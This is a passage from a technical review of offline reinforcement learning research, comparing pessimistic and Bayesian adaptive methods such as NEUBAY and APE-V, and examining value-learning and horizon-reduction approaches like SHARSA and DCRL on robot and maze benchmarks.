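Suppose a policy matches the expert in 990 of 1,000 logged states, but has a squared error of 1 in the ten states around a junction. Its training error is 0.01. When the policy controls a robot, the robot gets stuck at the junction and spends 90% of its time there, so the evaluation error is 0.9. The policy then learns to turn correctly through online trials. The evaluation error falls to almost zero, while the training error falls by only 0.01, which would be hard to see on a plot that runs up to 0.2. The robot visited only logged states throughout, and the original mistake could have come from a wrong value for an action it had not tried.

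The same effect helps explain why the evaluation error predicts returns so well. A failing policy often spends much of its time in the states where it fails, whatever the cause. To test the role of unseen states more directly, researchers would have to group the visited states by their distance from the data and measure the error in each group.

This objection applies less to the state-representation experiment, because the two policies had nearly identical errors in logged states, though averaging could still hide a small difference at one important junction. Together, the experiments are good evidence that error in logged states is a poor guide to performance, but they are less direct evidence that the states responsible for the failures were missing from the data.

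### Later work with similar measures

In 2025, Nguyen and Yoo used a related measure to compare their one-step flow policy with diffusion Q-learning. They trained both on HalfCheetah data from weaker policies, then compared each policy's actions with an expert's in states from a separate expert dataset. These states are the same for every policy, so a policy cannot raise its error by getting stuck. But the policies might not reach these states themselves.

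| Training data | Error, diffusion | Error, one-step flow | Score, diffusion | Score, one-step flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained policy | 0.462 | 0.458 | 51.1 | 63.8 |
| Earlier training history | 0.582 | 0.560 | 47.8 | 51.2 |

Nguyen and Yoo took the lower errors as evidence of better generalisation to unseen states, but the differences are small. The error fell by about 1% on the data from the half-trained policy, where the score rose by 25%, and by about 4% on the other dataset, where the score rose by 7%. Either the measure fails to capture most of what made the new policy better, or small differences in these states have large effects. They reported no margins of error for this measure, so even the direction of the smaller difference is uncertain.

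Other researchers have found large gains from online training without measuring where the policies' errors were. *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025) reports strong improvement on tasks where offline results had been limited, including a giant ant maze, and suggests that the offline dataset may have been the bottleneck. This fits the case for unseen states, but online training also tests actions and corrects value estimates in familiar states, so the higher scores can't be attributed to unseen states alone.

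Results from newer methods on the same data are harder to reconcile with the idea that IQL had already learned nearly everything it could from the data. The next table gives scores that Nguyen and Yoo reported for three of the datasets used in the central experiment. Flow Q-learning is the 2025 method that trains a second, one-step policy alongside a flow model.

| Dataset | IQL | Flow Q-learning | One-step flow |
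|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 70.0 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Ant, large maze | 47.5 | 83.0 | 76.1 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 51.0 | 50.5 | 69.0 |

All three methods learned from the same logs, so broader coverage cannot explain the gains. The newer methods may choose better actions in logged states, which would mean that IQL still had room to improve there. They may also behave better in unseen states, which would fit Park and colleagues' account. The methods differ in how they learn values and in how they represent and extract policies, so we cannot tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

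## The case for adapting during deployment

Most of the policies described so far choose an action from the current state alone. If such a policy drives a robot into a wall and the robot ends up where it started, the policy will choose in the same way again. The collision revealed information missing from the logs, but the policy can't use it.

In *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) argued that offline training should prepare a policy to learn from what happens during deployment. A fixed dataset usually fits many possible environments, which agree about the logged actions but differ elsewhere. The logs cannot show which one is real, but a few steps after deployment might.

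### Worst case and average case

Let J(π, m) be the expected return of policy π in a possible environment m. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, show that many pessimistic methods amount to preparing for the worst environment that fits the data:

maximise over π: the minimum over m of J(π, m)

The Bayesian alternative gives each environment a probability P(m | D), which depends on the dataset D and on how likely the environment seemed beforehand. It then maximises the average return:

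maximise over π: Σ P(m | D) × J(π, m)

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car crossing a city. Most logged trips use the main road and a few use a shorter side street. Suppose the main road takes 10 minutes and the side street is equally likely to be clear or blocked. The table gives made-up journey times for three plans.

| Plan | Street clear | Street blocked | Average | Worst |
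|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Side street, whatever happens | 4 | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Side street, turning back if blocked | 4 | 13 | 8.5 | 13 |

The worst-case objective selects the main road, and the average-case objective selects the plan that can turn back. That plan needs memory, because when the car returns to the junction, it is in the same place as before but should now take the main road. A policy based only on the car's position would turn into the side street again.

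### Why the best average policy needs memory

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best policy needs only the current state to choose an action. Ghosh and colleagues showed that this is generally not true when a policy has to do well on average over several possible environments. They described the problem as an imaginary task in which an environment is drawn from P(m | D) at the start of each episode and the program does not see which one. A policy's expected return in this task equals its average in the second formula.

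They call the task an *epistemic POMDP*. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a task in which part of the state is hidden, and "epistemic" means that the hidden part reflects the program's lack of knowledge. There is only one real environment, and its state has no such hidden part.

The policy needs only the current state and the current probability of each environment, not a record of every past step. After each step, the program multiplies each environment's probability by the chance that it would have produced the observed result, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the car meets a queue at the start of the side street, which happens 90% of the time if the street is blocked and 10% of the time if it is clear. The probability that the street is blocked then rises from 50% to 90%.

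Ghosh and colleagues proved that a policy without memory can perform arbitrarily worse than one with memory. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a line, and the exit is n steps away, equally likely to be at the left or the right end. An agent with memory can go right for n steps and, if it finds no exit, go left for 2n, which takes 2n steps on average. A policy without memory must move at random to have any chance of reaching both ends, which takes at least n²/2 steps on average. For n = 20, that is 40 steps compared with at least 200. Pessimism does not help, because the logs contain no evidence about either end.

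Their algorithm, APE-V, trains several Q-functions and gives each a weight. During an episode, it lowers the weights of those whose predictions fit badly with what has just happened, and the policy takes the weights as an input. They tested it in a room with four doors, where a picture shows which one is unlocked and the program may misclassify unfamiliar pictures. APE-V could often get out even if only one of its five Q-functions had classified the picture correctly. A pessimistic version did worse than a single Q-function. It often stood still because every door had a low value under at least one Q-function.

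APE-V's gains on D4RL were small. It averaged 81.1 on five locomotion datasets, compared with 80.0 for SAC-N, a pessimistic ensemble method. Ghosh and colleagues suggested that these datasets rarely leave several clearly different possibilities open, so a policy has little to find out. APE-V also trains its Q-functions with SAC-N, so the comparison does not show how well adaptation works without pessimism.

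### An arm that nobody has pulled

Ni and colleagues removed pessimism altogether, first in a bandit with two arms. Arm 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The logs contain 1,000 pulls of arm 0 and none of arm 1. The researchers trained an ensemble of networks to predict the rewards. The networks all predicted about 0.5 for arm 0, but their predictions for arm 1 differed from one another about ten times as much.

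A pessimistic agent subtracts a penalty proportional to this disagreement, much like a lower confidence bound. If the penalty is strong enough, the agent pulls arm 0 every time, regardless of arm 1's true reward. The Bayesian agent trains without a penalty on imagined bandits, one for each network, in which arm 1 is sometimes better than arm 0 and sometimes worse. It can remember earlier rewards, so it learns to try arm 1 briefly and then settle on whichever arm seems better.

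In tests of 100 pulls, the pessimistic agent did slightly better when arm 1 yielded less than 0.5, because the Bayesian agent wasted a few pulls on it. When arm 1 yielded more, the Bayesian agent did clearly better.

A calculation shows why the gains and losses are so unequal. Suppose one agent pulls arm 1 ten times and then always chooses the better arm, while another always pulls arm 0. The second agent has an expected total reward of 50.

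| Arm 1 pays | Always arm 0 | Ten trial pulls, then the better arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 45.1 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 48 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99 |

The trial gives up at most 5 units of reward, but if the agent finds that arm 1 is better, it gains on every later pull. Ten pulls can mislead the agent, but if arm 1's mean reward is 0.3 or 0.7, their average falls on the wrong side of 0.5 only about 5% of the time.

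This agent can switch arms after a bad result, so trying an untested arm is much less risky than it was for the program in the earlier bandit with arms A and B. This advantage depends on the agent seeing the rewards and having enough pulls left to use what it learns. The imagined bandits it trained on must also be realistic. If nearly all untested arms were bad, an agent that trained on bandits where half of them are good would explore too much.

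### How NEUBAY avoids a penalty

A robot's actions also change its state, so the agent has to imagine whole sequences of events. Ni and colleagues' algorithm for such tasks is called NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian". It works as follows:

1. Train 128 networks on the logs to predict the next state and reward, and keep the 100 most accurate. Each is a *world model*, which can act as a simulator.
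2. Pick one world model and a point in a logged trajectory. Let the policy act from there while the model predicts the results. This imagined trajectory is called a *rollout*.
3. Measure how much the 100 models disagree at each step, and end the rollout if they disagree more than they do on any logged step.
4. Train the policy and its Q-function on the logged and imagined steps, without a penalty for uncertainty.

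The policy's memory covers the whole episode. Each rollout uses a single model throughout because the model represents one possible environment, which the policy has to identify from the results of its actions.

Without a penalty, overestimated values could ruin the policy, as they did in the experiments on unprotected algorithms. Long rollouts restrain them. After H imagined steps, the value at the start of a rollout has the target:

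r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H × Q(end of rollout)

The rewards come from the world model. Only the last term is a bootstrapped value estimate, and its weight shrinks as the rollout gets longer. If that estimate is too high by 100 and the discount is 0.99, the error raises the value at the start by about 95 for a 5-step rollout, 53 for 64 steps, 8 for 256 and 0.6 for 512. NEUBAY updates one step at a time, but repeated updates along a rollout have the same combined effect.

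The drawback is that the program relies more on the world model, whose errors can also accumulate. Earlier methods therefore usually stopped rollouts after 1 to 20 steps and added a penalty. NEUBAY's cut-off ends a rollout where the models are least reliable. NEUBAY also uses layer normalisation inside the models, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. Without layer normalisation, the worst prediction errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests.

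In 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, and the longest rollouts lasted 256 to 1,000 steps. Ni and colleagues also tried a stricter cut-off, set at the 90th percentile of disagreement on the logged steps. Rollouts then typically lasted 1 to 10 steps, the Q-values rose far above the actual returns, and the score fell to 5 or less on 16 of 28 datasets. On mixed half-trained and expert Hopper data, the score was 3.2 with rollouts fixed at 10 steps and 115.8 with rollouts fixed at 256 steps.

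These tests are strong evidence that long rollouts can achieve much of what a penalty does. NEUBAY is still somewhat conservative, though, because it uses the lower of two Q-estimates in its targets, as many online algorithms do.

### Results on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on D4RL and on NeoRL, a similar set of walking tasks whose logs cover less because they come from more predictable policies. The next table compares NEUBAY's average scores with those of the best pessimistic or behaviour-regularised method in each group. VIPO and LEQ are pessimistic methods that also learn a world model.

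| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 35.2 (ReBRAC) |
| Ant mazes | 6 | 28.9 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on 3 of them. Ni and colleagues expected it to do best where the logged data is poor, because a policy then has the most to gain from going beyond that data. They counted it among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, and only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage.

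The results on poor data are less convincing than the bandit example would lead one to expect. On logs from a random Walker2d policy, NEUBAY scored 34.1 and the next best method scored 27.9. But NEUBAY scored 0 on three of the four low-quality robot-hand datasets. A policy can discover a better arm in one pull, but it is unlikely to find the long sequence of precise movements needed to open a door by brief experiment.

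NEUBAY failed worst on the ant mazes, scoring 0 and 0.5 on the two large-maze datasets, where LEQ scored about 60. The ant gets no useful reward signal until it reaches the goal, and it often stayed near the start or ran into walls.

These scores also have the tuning problem described earlier, since the researchers tuned two settings for each dataset in the real environment.

### How much came from adapting

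NEUBAY differs from pessimistic methods in several ways, so its scores alone do not show that adapting during deployment helps. Ni and colleagues changed one part at a time. The table leaves out the robot-hand and ant-maze datasets where NEUBAY scored about 0.

| Tasks | NEUBAY | Early cut-off | Small penalty | Large penalty | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 22.5 | 79.8 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
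| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 16.7 | 61.5 | 42.5 | 66.8 |
| Robot hand | 42.2 | 1.9 | 33.7 | 34.1 | 36.4 |
| Ant mazes | 43.2 | 32.7 | 5.0 | 12.0 | 1.3 |

The last column is awkward for the Bayesian argument because a policy without memory cannot adapt within an episode, yet it did slightly better than the full version on NeoRL. It did worse on D4RL locomotion because of a single dataset, the Hopper training history, where it scored 47.2 and the full version 110.6. On the other eleven datasets, it averaged 78.4 and the full version 77.4. The locomotion results are therefore mainly evidence for long rollouts. Ni and colleagues suggest that one observation of a walking robot often reveals enough about which model is running. In the ant mazes, where the program is unsure of the layout, memory was essential.

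NEUBAY's cut-off may also limit how much adapting it can learn. Under the same rule, an imagined episode of the two-armed bandit would have ended with the first pull of arm 1, because the networks' predictions differed far more for that arm than for arm 0. The agent could never have practised testing the arm and then acting on the result. The rule that keeps NEUBAY's rollouts reliable also keeps the agent from practising in the situations where learning during deployment would matter most.

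The effect of a penalty depended heavily on the dataset. A moderate penalty raised the score on half-trained Hopper data from 54.2 to 105.8, but lowered it on half-trained Walker2d data from 106.4 to 77.9. So pessimism still helped in some cases, even with long rollouts.

### Preparing a policy for later learning

In a September 2026 position paper, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues extend the argument beyond a single episode. They argue that if a policy will keep improving after deployment, offline training should produce an *adaptive policy prior*, a starting policy that is good at learning from new experience. It needs memory, a tendency to explore uncertain actions and the ability to correct its own mistakes.

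After offline training, a policy may adapt through memory alone, by searching through imagined futures before acting, by taking gradient steps at test time, or through a long period of online training. The proposal differs from the common practice of training offline and then continuing online. Researchers who follow that practice usually treat offline training as a way to get a good first score, but under the proposal they would also judge it by how fast the policy improves.

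Their main argument is that excessive caution can slow later learning. If offline training reduces an action's probability in some state to 0.1%, the policy will try it on average once in 1,000 visits to that state, even if it is the best action. Online training could eventually correct this, but only with many trials.

The proposal also addresses the problem of unseen states. In such a state, a policy with memory can switch to different actions when its current ones are not working. It can benefit from this without deliberately taking risks. In the room with four doors, the robot that has found one door locked only has to avoid trying it again.

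There is still little evidence for the broader claim. The position paper itself notes that existing benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves after deployment, and that most tests of adaptability have used bandit-like problems or simple changes to existing tasks. It proposes scoring policies on their total return over several episodes. Its open questions include which datasets favour adaptive policies over fixed ones.

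### When exploration is unsafe or impossible

The strongest reason to prefer pessimism is that some mistakes cannot be undone. Suppose a new drug dose has a 95% chance of being a little better for a patient, worth 1, and a 5% chance of causing serious harm, worth −10. Its average value is 0.45, so maximising average value means giving the drug, but a hospital may reasonably refuse. A policy with memory could stop after the first injury, but that patient would already have been harmed.

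In other settings, the agent can explore but learns nothing from it. It may face a decision only once, see the result only after the episode is over, or not see rewards after deployment. The Bayesian agent in the bandit would then have no way to tell which arm was better.

Both research groups accept part of this objection. The NEUBAY paper says that users can bring back the penalty where safety matters. The position paper allows for moderate pessimism and says that adaptive policies can avoid risk while still learning from what they observe. This narrows the disagreement considerably, to how much caution to build in before anyone knows what the policy will face.

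One option is to wait until deployment to choose between optimism and pessimism. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes HiP3, which trains a pool of policies offline. Some pursue the highest return a world model predicts, and others keep to states and actions where the model's predictions are more certain. After deployment, HiP3 selects a policy for each state based on the rewards so far, and continues to train the one it selects.

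In the experiments that motivated this design, the most optimistic policy did best when the researchers changed the task's rewards and physics, and the most pessimistic did best when the task stayed the same. This pattern recurred in four controlled settings with different tasks and data quality. The paper reports that HiP3 had the best average results on both changed and unchanged tasks.

The number of trials available also matters. Ni and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of bandits by Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvári, which found that optimism can be the better choice during online learning, depending on how much interaction is possible. HiP3 needs interaction to choose among its policies and to improve them, so a user who cannot run trials must still choose a level of caution in advance.

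## Is the value function or the policy the weaker part?

Most new methods change both the value function and the policy, so an algorithm's overall score rarely shows which change made the difference. Seohong Park led two studies that tried to separate the two effects, and their results suggest different answers. In 2024, Park and colleagues found that the step from values to policy was often the weaker part. In 2025, Park and colleagues found that standard methods failed on some long tasks even with a billion logged steps, and they traced much of the failure to errors that build up in the value function.

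### Giving values and policy different amounts of data

The 2024 experiments used algorithms that finish training the Q-function before they extract a policy from it, so Park and colleagues could give each part a different amount of data and score every combination. They called the resulting grid a *data-scaling matrix*. Suppose a robot scores 20 when both parts learn from a small dataset. If more data for the Q-function raises the score to 22, while more data for the policy raises it to 60, the policy is limiting performance.

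They trained Q-functions with SARSA, implicit Q-learning (IQL) or contrastive RL, which learns to recognise the states that tend to follow an action in the logs. They then extracted policies by weighted cloning (AWR), by following the Q-function's gradient with a cloning term added (DDPG+BC), or by picking the best of several actions sampled from a clone (SfBC). With eight environments and eight random seeds per cell, the grids took 15,488 training runs.

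The table gives the average score over the whole grid for eight of the sixteen combinations of task and value-learning method. The scales differ between tasks.

| Task | Values | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExORL walker | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| ExORL walker | SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Ant, large maze, any goal | Contrastive RL | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Kitchen | IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
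| D4RL Hopper | IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Robot arm with camera images | IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| Ant, large maze, one goal | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Ant, large maze, one goal | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DDPG+BC beat or roughly matched AWR in 15 of the 16 combinations, all except the robot arm with IQL. On the ExORL walker, replacing IQL with SARSA hardly changed the score, but replacing DDPG+BC with AWR halved it.

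In the ant maze with one goal, by contrast, value learning mattered more than policy extraction. Every extraction method scored 0 with SARSA values and between 12 and 24 with IQL values. Park and colleagues noted that this task combines sparse rewards, poor data and long trajectories, and named it as the exception to their finding that extraction often matters more than value learning.

Which part was weaker also depended on the strength of the cloning term. In the ant maze with any goal, a strong term in DDPG+BC kept the policy so close to the data that extra policy data helped most. With a weak term, the policy followed the Q-function more closely, and extra value data helped most. A middle setting raised scores across the whole grid, even with only 100,000 logged steps. AWR was limited by policy data at every strength tested.

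The grids don't directly test the older diagnosis. All three value-learning methods avoid evaluating unseen actions during training, so the Q-functions already had some protection against extrapolation error. More policy data also contains more states, so a policy that improves with it may have been limited by the range of states in its training data as well as by the extraction method.

### Why AWR makes poor use of values

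Park and colleagues gave three explanations for AWR's weakness, one of which is that AWR only reweights logged actions, while DDPG+BC can move beyond them. On the ExORL walker, AWR's actions clustered around zero, and DDPG+BC's were much more spread out.

AWR can also learn from very few steps. Its weights are exponential, so a step with weight e^10 counts as much as about 3,000 steps with weight e^2. When Park and colleagues used a high setting on the smallest ant-maze dataset, the AWR policy overfitted severely. DDPG+BC does not weight the logged steps, so a few steps cannot dominate.

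Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) gives even bad actions a positive weight. If the logs contain no better action in the same state, an expressive network can memorise the bad one, as it would in ordinary behaviour cloning.

Park and colleagues concluded that practitioners should always use a method like DDPG+BC, which includes a behaviour-cloning term. AWR and SfBC, the two methods it was compared with, also keep the policy close to the data. The results therefore favour one form of behaviour regularisation over two others, and give no reason to abandon regularisation.

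### Letting a clone propose the actions

Newer evidence weakens the advice to always use DDPG+BC. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a flow model purely to clone the data, then froze it. At each step, they used a separately trained Q-function to choose one of the actions the model proposed. SfBC, which usually came second to DDPG+BC in 2024, selects actions in the same way.

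On 30 OGBench tasks with IQL values, this selection had an average success rate of 68.5%, compared with 47.9% for a flow policy that learned from the values during training. The gain was much smaller in the closest comparison with DDPG+BC. That comparison uses values from *Transitive RL* (2025), which builds the value of a long route from the values of its parts and whose standard policy follows the gradient of the Q-function. Replacing that policy with a clone and selection raised the average from about 51% to 57%.

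Letting the Q-function choose among even a few proposals can greatly improve success. On a task with two cubes, the clone succeeded 5% of the time with one proposal, 69% with two and 77% with four. The effect is so large because the Q-function chooses again at every step. With 32 proposals, success fell to 62%. Lin and colleagues attribute such declines to the older problem of the Q-function overrating unusual actions.

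Lin and colleagues explain the overall gain by saying that training a policy on a flawed Q-function draws it towards overrated actions. A test on a puzzle task suggests that this is only part of the reason. The original IQL policy succeeded 32% of the time. When they used the Q-function to select among several of that policy's actions, success rose to as much as 72%. It reached 78% when the frozen clone proposed the actions. Most of the gain came from selection at test time, whichever policy was used.

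The 2024 result probably differs partly because the behaviour-cloned policy is a flow model, which can produce distinct actions that a simpler policy would average.

### A billion logged steps

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park and colleagues asked whether more data and larger networks would be enough to solve hard tasks. They chose four tasks from OGBench, extending one. In the first, a robot arm arranges eight cubes. In the next two, it solves a puzzle in which pressing a button also switches the neighbouring ones. One version has 20 buttons (about a million possible patterns) and the other has 24 (about 17 million). In the fourth, a simulated humanoid crosses a giant maze.

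Scripted controllers produced between 1 million and 1 billion steps for each task by moving random cubes, pressing random buttons or walking to random places. The learner then had to reach particular goals that the scripts had not been written to reach.

The researchers removed as many other difficulties as they could. The learner received exact positions instead of images, and the goal described only what mattered, such as the positions of the cubes. They also removed some test goals that might require generalisation beyond the data. To check the data's coverage, they showed that standard methods trained on data from the same scripts did well on versions with fewer cubes or buttons.

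The next table gives success rates in per cent with a billion logged steps. SAC+BC is soft actor-critic with a behaviour-cloning term, much like TD3+BC. The methods in the last three columns shorten the horizon in ways explained below. The maze figures are from 1 million training updates and the others from about 5 million.

| Task | Flow cloning | IQL | Contrastive RL | SAC+BC | SAC+BC, n-step | Two-level cloning | SHARSA |
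|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 21 |
| 20 buttons | 0 | 19 | 19 | 16 | 71 | 5 | 96 |
| 24 buttons | 0 | 12 | 12 | 16 | 36 | 4 | 71 |
| Giant maze | 0 | 3 | 62 | 5 | 82 | 19 | 48 |

More data barely helped the standard methods. On the 20-button puzzle, IQL scored 20% with 10 million steps, 20% with 100 million and 19% with a billion. In each case, it reached one of the five test goals almost every time and never reached the other four.

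Larger networks did not solve the problem either. With SAC+BC, Park and colleagues trained models of up to 591 million parameters, about 35 times the usual size, for eight days. Scores rose on some tasks, but the eight-cube task remained unsolved. They also tried transformers, flow policies, ten Q-networks, different learning rates, larger batches and five times as much training. Several of these changes helped in the giant maze, but none came close to solving all four tasks.

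Poor extraction by AWR can't explain these failures, because the researchers had already replaced it with DDPG+BC in their version of IQL.

### The combination lock

Park and colleagues built an artificial task called a *combination lock* to isolate the effect of a long horizon on values. It has H ordered states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the last state, and rewards are not discounted. The correct actions and the order of the states are random, so the agent has to memorise the correct action in each state.

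The researchers trained two versions of the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard Q-learning algorithm for tasks with a few discrete actions. The one-step version uses the ordinary Q-learning target. The 64-step version adds up 64 logged rewards before it uses an estimated value, much as NEUBAY's long rollouts add up imagined rewards.

Each version learned from data suited to it, which covered correct and wrong actions evenly in every state. No states or actions were unseen, so the usual reasons for pessimism did not apply.

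The success rate of the one-step version fell faster as H increased from 256 to 4,096. The two versions had similar *update errors* (the gaps between their values and the targets they were trained towards), but the one-step version had a much larger *Q error* (the gap between an estimated value and the true value). The Q error also grew with distance from the end of the lock.

To see how both findings can be true, suppose every update overestimates a value by 0.01. In a lock with 512 states, the first state is 511 steps from the end, so a one-step learner passes its value back through about 511 updates and the error reaches about 5. A 64-step learner needs about 8 updates, so the error reaches 0.08. In the first state, the correct action is worth −511 and the wrong one −512. An error of 5 can easily hide that difference of 1, unless it affects both actions equally.

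The bound by Kumar and colleagues describes this build-up of errors, except that here the new errors arise at actions the data cover well. Changing the network size, the learning rate or the speed of the target network improved the one-step version little or not at all.

The lock is harder than most robot tasks because its random order prevents useful generalisation between neighbouring states. It shows that errors can accumulate without unseen actions, but not how much this accumulation contributes to the failure on the four robot tasks.

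### Shortening the horizon

The direct test on the robots compares SAC+BC with its n-step version, which uses the same networks and differs only in its targets. The n-step version adds up 25 or 50 logged rewards before it uses an estimated value. With 50, information about a reward 3,000 steps away passes through 60 updates instead of 3,000. Success rose from 16% to 71% on the 20-button puzzle and from 5% to 82% in the giant maze, which is strong evidence that long chains of updates had been limiting performance on these tasks.

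The n-step version still scored 0 on the eight cubes, where changing the policy helped instead. Even with perfect values, a policy has to learn which action suits each combination of state and distant goal, and that mapping can be hard to represent. Two-level cloning splits the problem between one policy that proposes a nearby *subgoal* and another that chooses actions to reach it. This raised success on the eight cubes from 0 to 27% without using a value function, so the improvement must have come from the policy.

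Park and colleagues combined both ideas in SHARSA, which works as follows:

1. Train one flow model to predict the state that the logs reach 25 or 50 steps later, given the current state and the final goal.
2. Train a second flow model to predict the action that leads towards such a subgoal.
3. Use SARSA over the same number of steps to learn how valuable each subgoal is.
4. At test time, propose 32 subgoals, pick the one with the highest value and let the second model choose the action.

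SHARSA avoids DDPG+BC, the gradient method that the 2024 study recommended, at least for choosing subgoals. Gradients are used to make small adjustments, which are possible for the force on a joint but not for a button that is either pressed or unpressed. When the researchers chose subgoals with DDPG+BC instead, performance fell, especially on the puzzles.

SHARSA and a variant that also selects among low-level actions were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks. But no method reached the fifth goal of the 24-button puzzle with any amount of data. On the eight cubes, SHARSA's success fell from 36% with 100 million steps to 21% with a billion, and nearly all of the remaining success came from one goal. Two-level cloning, which doesn't use values, scored higher on this task, so choosing subgoals by value gave no overall benefit there.

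### How the two studies fit together

The two studies tested different conditions. In 2024, value learning worked reasonably well on most of the tasks, and changing the extraction method showed how little AWR used the learned values. In 2025, Park and colleagues started with better extraction, more expressive policies and datasets 100 times as large, and they also tried to remove the need to generalise to unseen states. With those limits reduced, task length became the main obstacle. There was already some sign of this in the 2024 single-goal ant maze, where trajectories were long and value learning mattered more.

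Findings still conflict on what to do next. In 2024, Park and colleagues recommended broader data for the value function, along with better policy extraction and generalisation, as a general approach. In 2025 experiments on long tasks, a thousand times more data often brought no improvement until the researchers also changed how values or policies handled the horizon.

The 2025 results can't show how often unseen states matter in practice, because the study was designed to exclude them, though it may not have done so completely. The researchers identify only one test goal as removed, and it belongs to an easier task with two cubes. Good results with two cubes also can't show that the logs cover the arrangements of eight, since the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with each added cube. Some failures with eight cubes could therefore still be due to missing data.

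SHARSA's advantage also depends on favourable conditions. *QHyer* (2026) reports that an adapted version of SHARSA succeeded only 12.1% of the time on the 24-button puzzle with the ordinary OGBench data. The paper attributes such drops to SHARSA's reliance on exact goal descriptions or very large datasets.

### What a shorter horizon can hide

Nidadala and Guthi (2026) object in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that shortening the horizon can remove the information needed to find the best policy. They accept that it improves benchmark scores, but construct small tasks in which it must fail, even with unlimited data.

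In one task, the agent can be greedy or patient at each of 11 steps. Each greedy action earns 1, but taking any greedy action leads to one penalty of 100 at the end. Always being greedy earns 11 − 100 = −89, and always being patient earns 0. A learner that adds up only the first 11 rewards leaves out the penalty, so it chooses to be greedy.

In another task, the first action decides the final reward, but the learner sees only short windows that start after that action. In a third, the logs contain two routes that look identical to the learner until after the window ends. Nidadala and Guthi call a problem *H-sufficient* if windows of length H contain enough information to identify the best policy. None of the three tasks meets this condition.

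The objection is sound for learners that ignore everything outside the window, but SHARSA and n-step SAC+BC include in their targets an estimated value for the state at the end of the window. In the greedy task, if the state records whether the agent has been greedy, this value can carry the penalty back. If the state doesn't record it, one-step Q-learning would fail too, and the fault would be in the state description. SHARSA also trains on windows that include the action to be judged.

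A weaker form of the objection does apply to SHARSA. Its value estimates rely on the logged actions within each window being reasonably good. Suppose a robot in the logs turns towards the exit, then wanders for 40 moves before reaching it. With a discount of 0.99, a 50-step return gives the turn a value of about 0.67. A longer route that takes 20 moves gets 0.82, so the learner ranks it higher, even if other logs show that the exit was two moves from the turn. One-step learning could combine the turn with the shorter ending and value it at 0.98.

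Several newer methods try to keep the benefit of long windows without this bias. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) argues that a fixed window can hide important short-range decisions, and lets the window vary. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) uses the logged rewards to limit how far apart the values at two points on a trajectory can be, since the best policy should do at least as well as the logged actions. The method adds a penalty only when the estimates violate these limits, and the paper reports consistent gains over both one-step and n-step learning.

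### Progress on the same tasks in 2026

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, report a large improvement on three of the four tasks. Their method, DCRL, assumes that actions have predictable results and defines the value of a route as γ raised to the number of steps. The value of a whole route is then the product of the values of its two halves:

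V(start, goal) = V(start, midpoint) × V(midpoint, goal)

DCRL repeatedly splits a logged route in half until it reaches single steps, each with a value of γ. It trains on the single steps first, then on pairs of steps, and so on up to the full route, so a long route's value depends on the values of shorter routes, which have already had some training. A second training objective joins parts of different trajectories to find shorter routes.

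For a route of 2,048 steps, if both methods can learn 64-step stretches directly, n-step learning needs a chain of 31 estimates and DCRL needs 5. In a new version of the combination-lock test, DCRL's Q error stayed almost flat as the lock grew longer, while the error of ordinary 64-step learning rose quickly. When Jeon and Lee reversed the order of training, success in the giant maze fell from 93% to 18%.

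| Task | n-step learning | Transitive RL | SHARSA | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant maze | 78 | 79 | 42 | 93 |
| 20 buttons | 92 | 97 | 90 | 100 |
| 24 buttons | 53 | 51 | 55 | 87 |
| Four cubes, 100 million steps | 21 | 0 | 74 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |

DCRL's lead over SHARSA may be partly due to short training. Jeon and Lee's scores for several standard methods are identical to those that Park and colleagues reported after 1 million updates. After about 5 million, SHARSA had reached 96% and 71% on the two puzzles and 21% on the eight cubes. DCRL's 87% on the 24-button puzzle is still well above any result from 2025, and DCRL reached it without subgoals. This supports the view that errors in long-range values were the main obstacle on the puzzles and in the maze.

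Other researchers have used learned simulators on the same tasks. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) reports the best results among such methods on three of the tasks.

SHARSA still leads on both cube tasks, although they have shorter horizons than the giant maze, where DCRL does best. Jeon and Lee conclude from this that task length cannot be the only source of difficulty.

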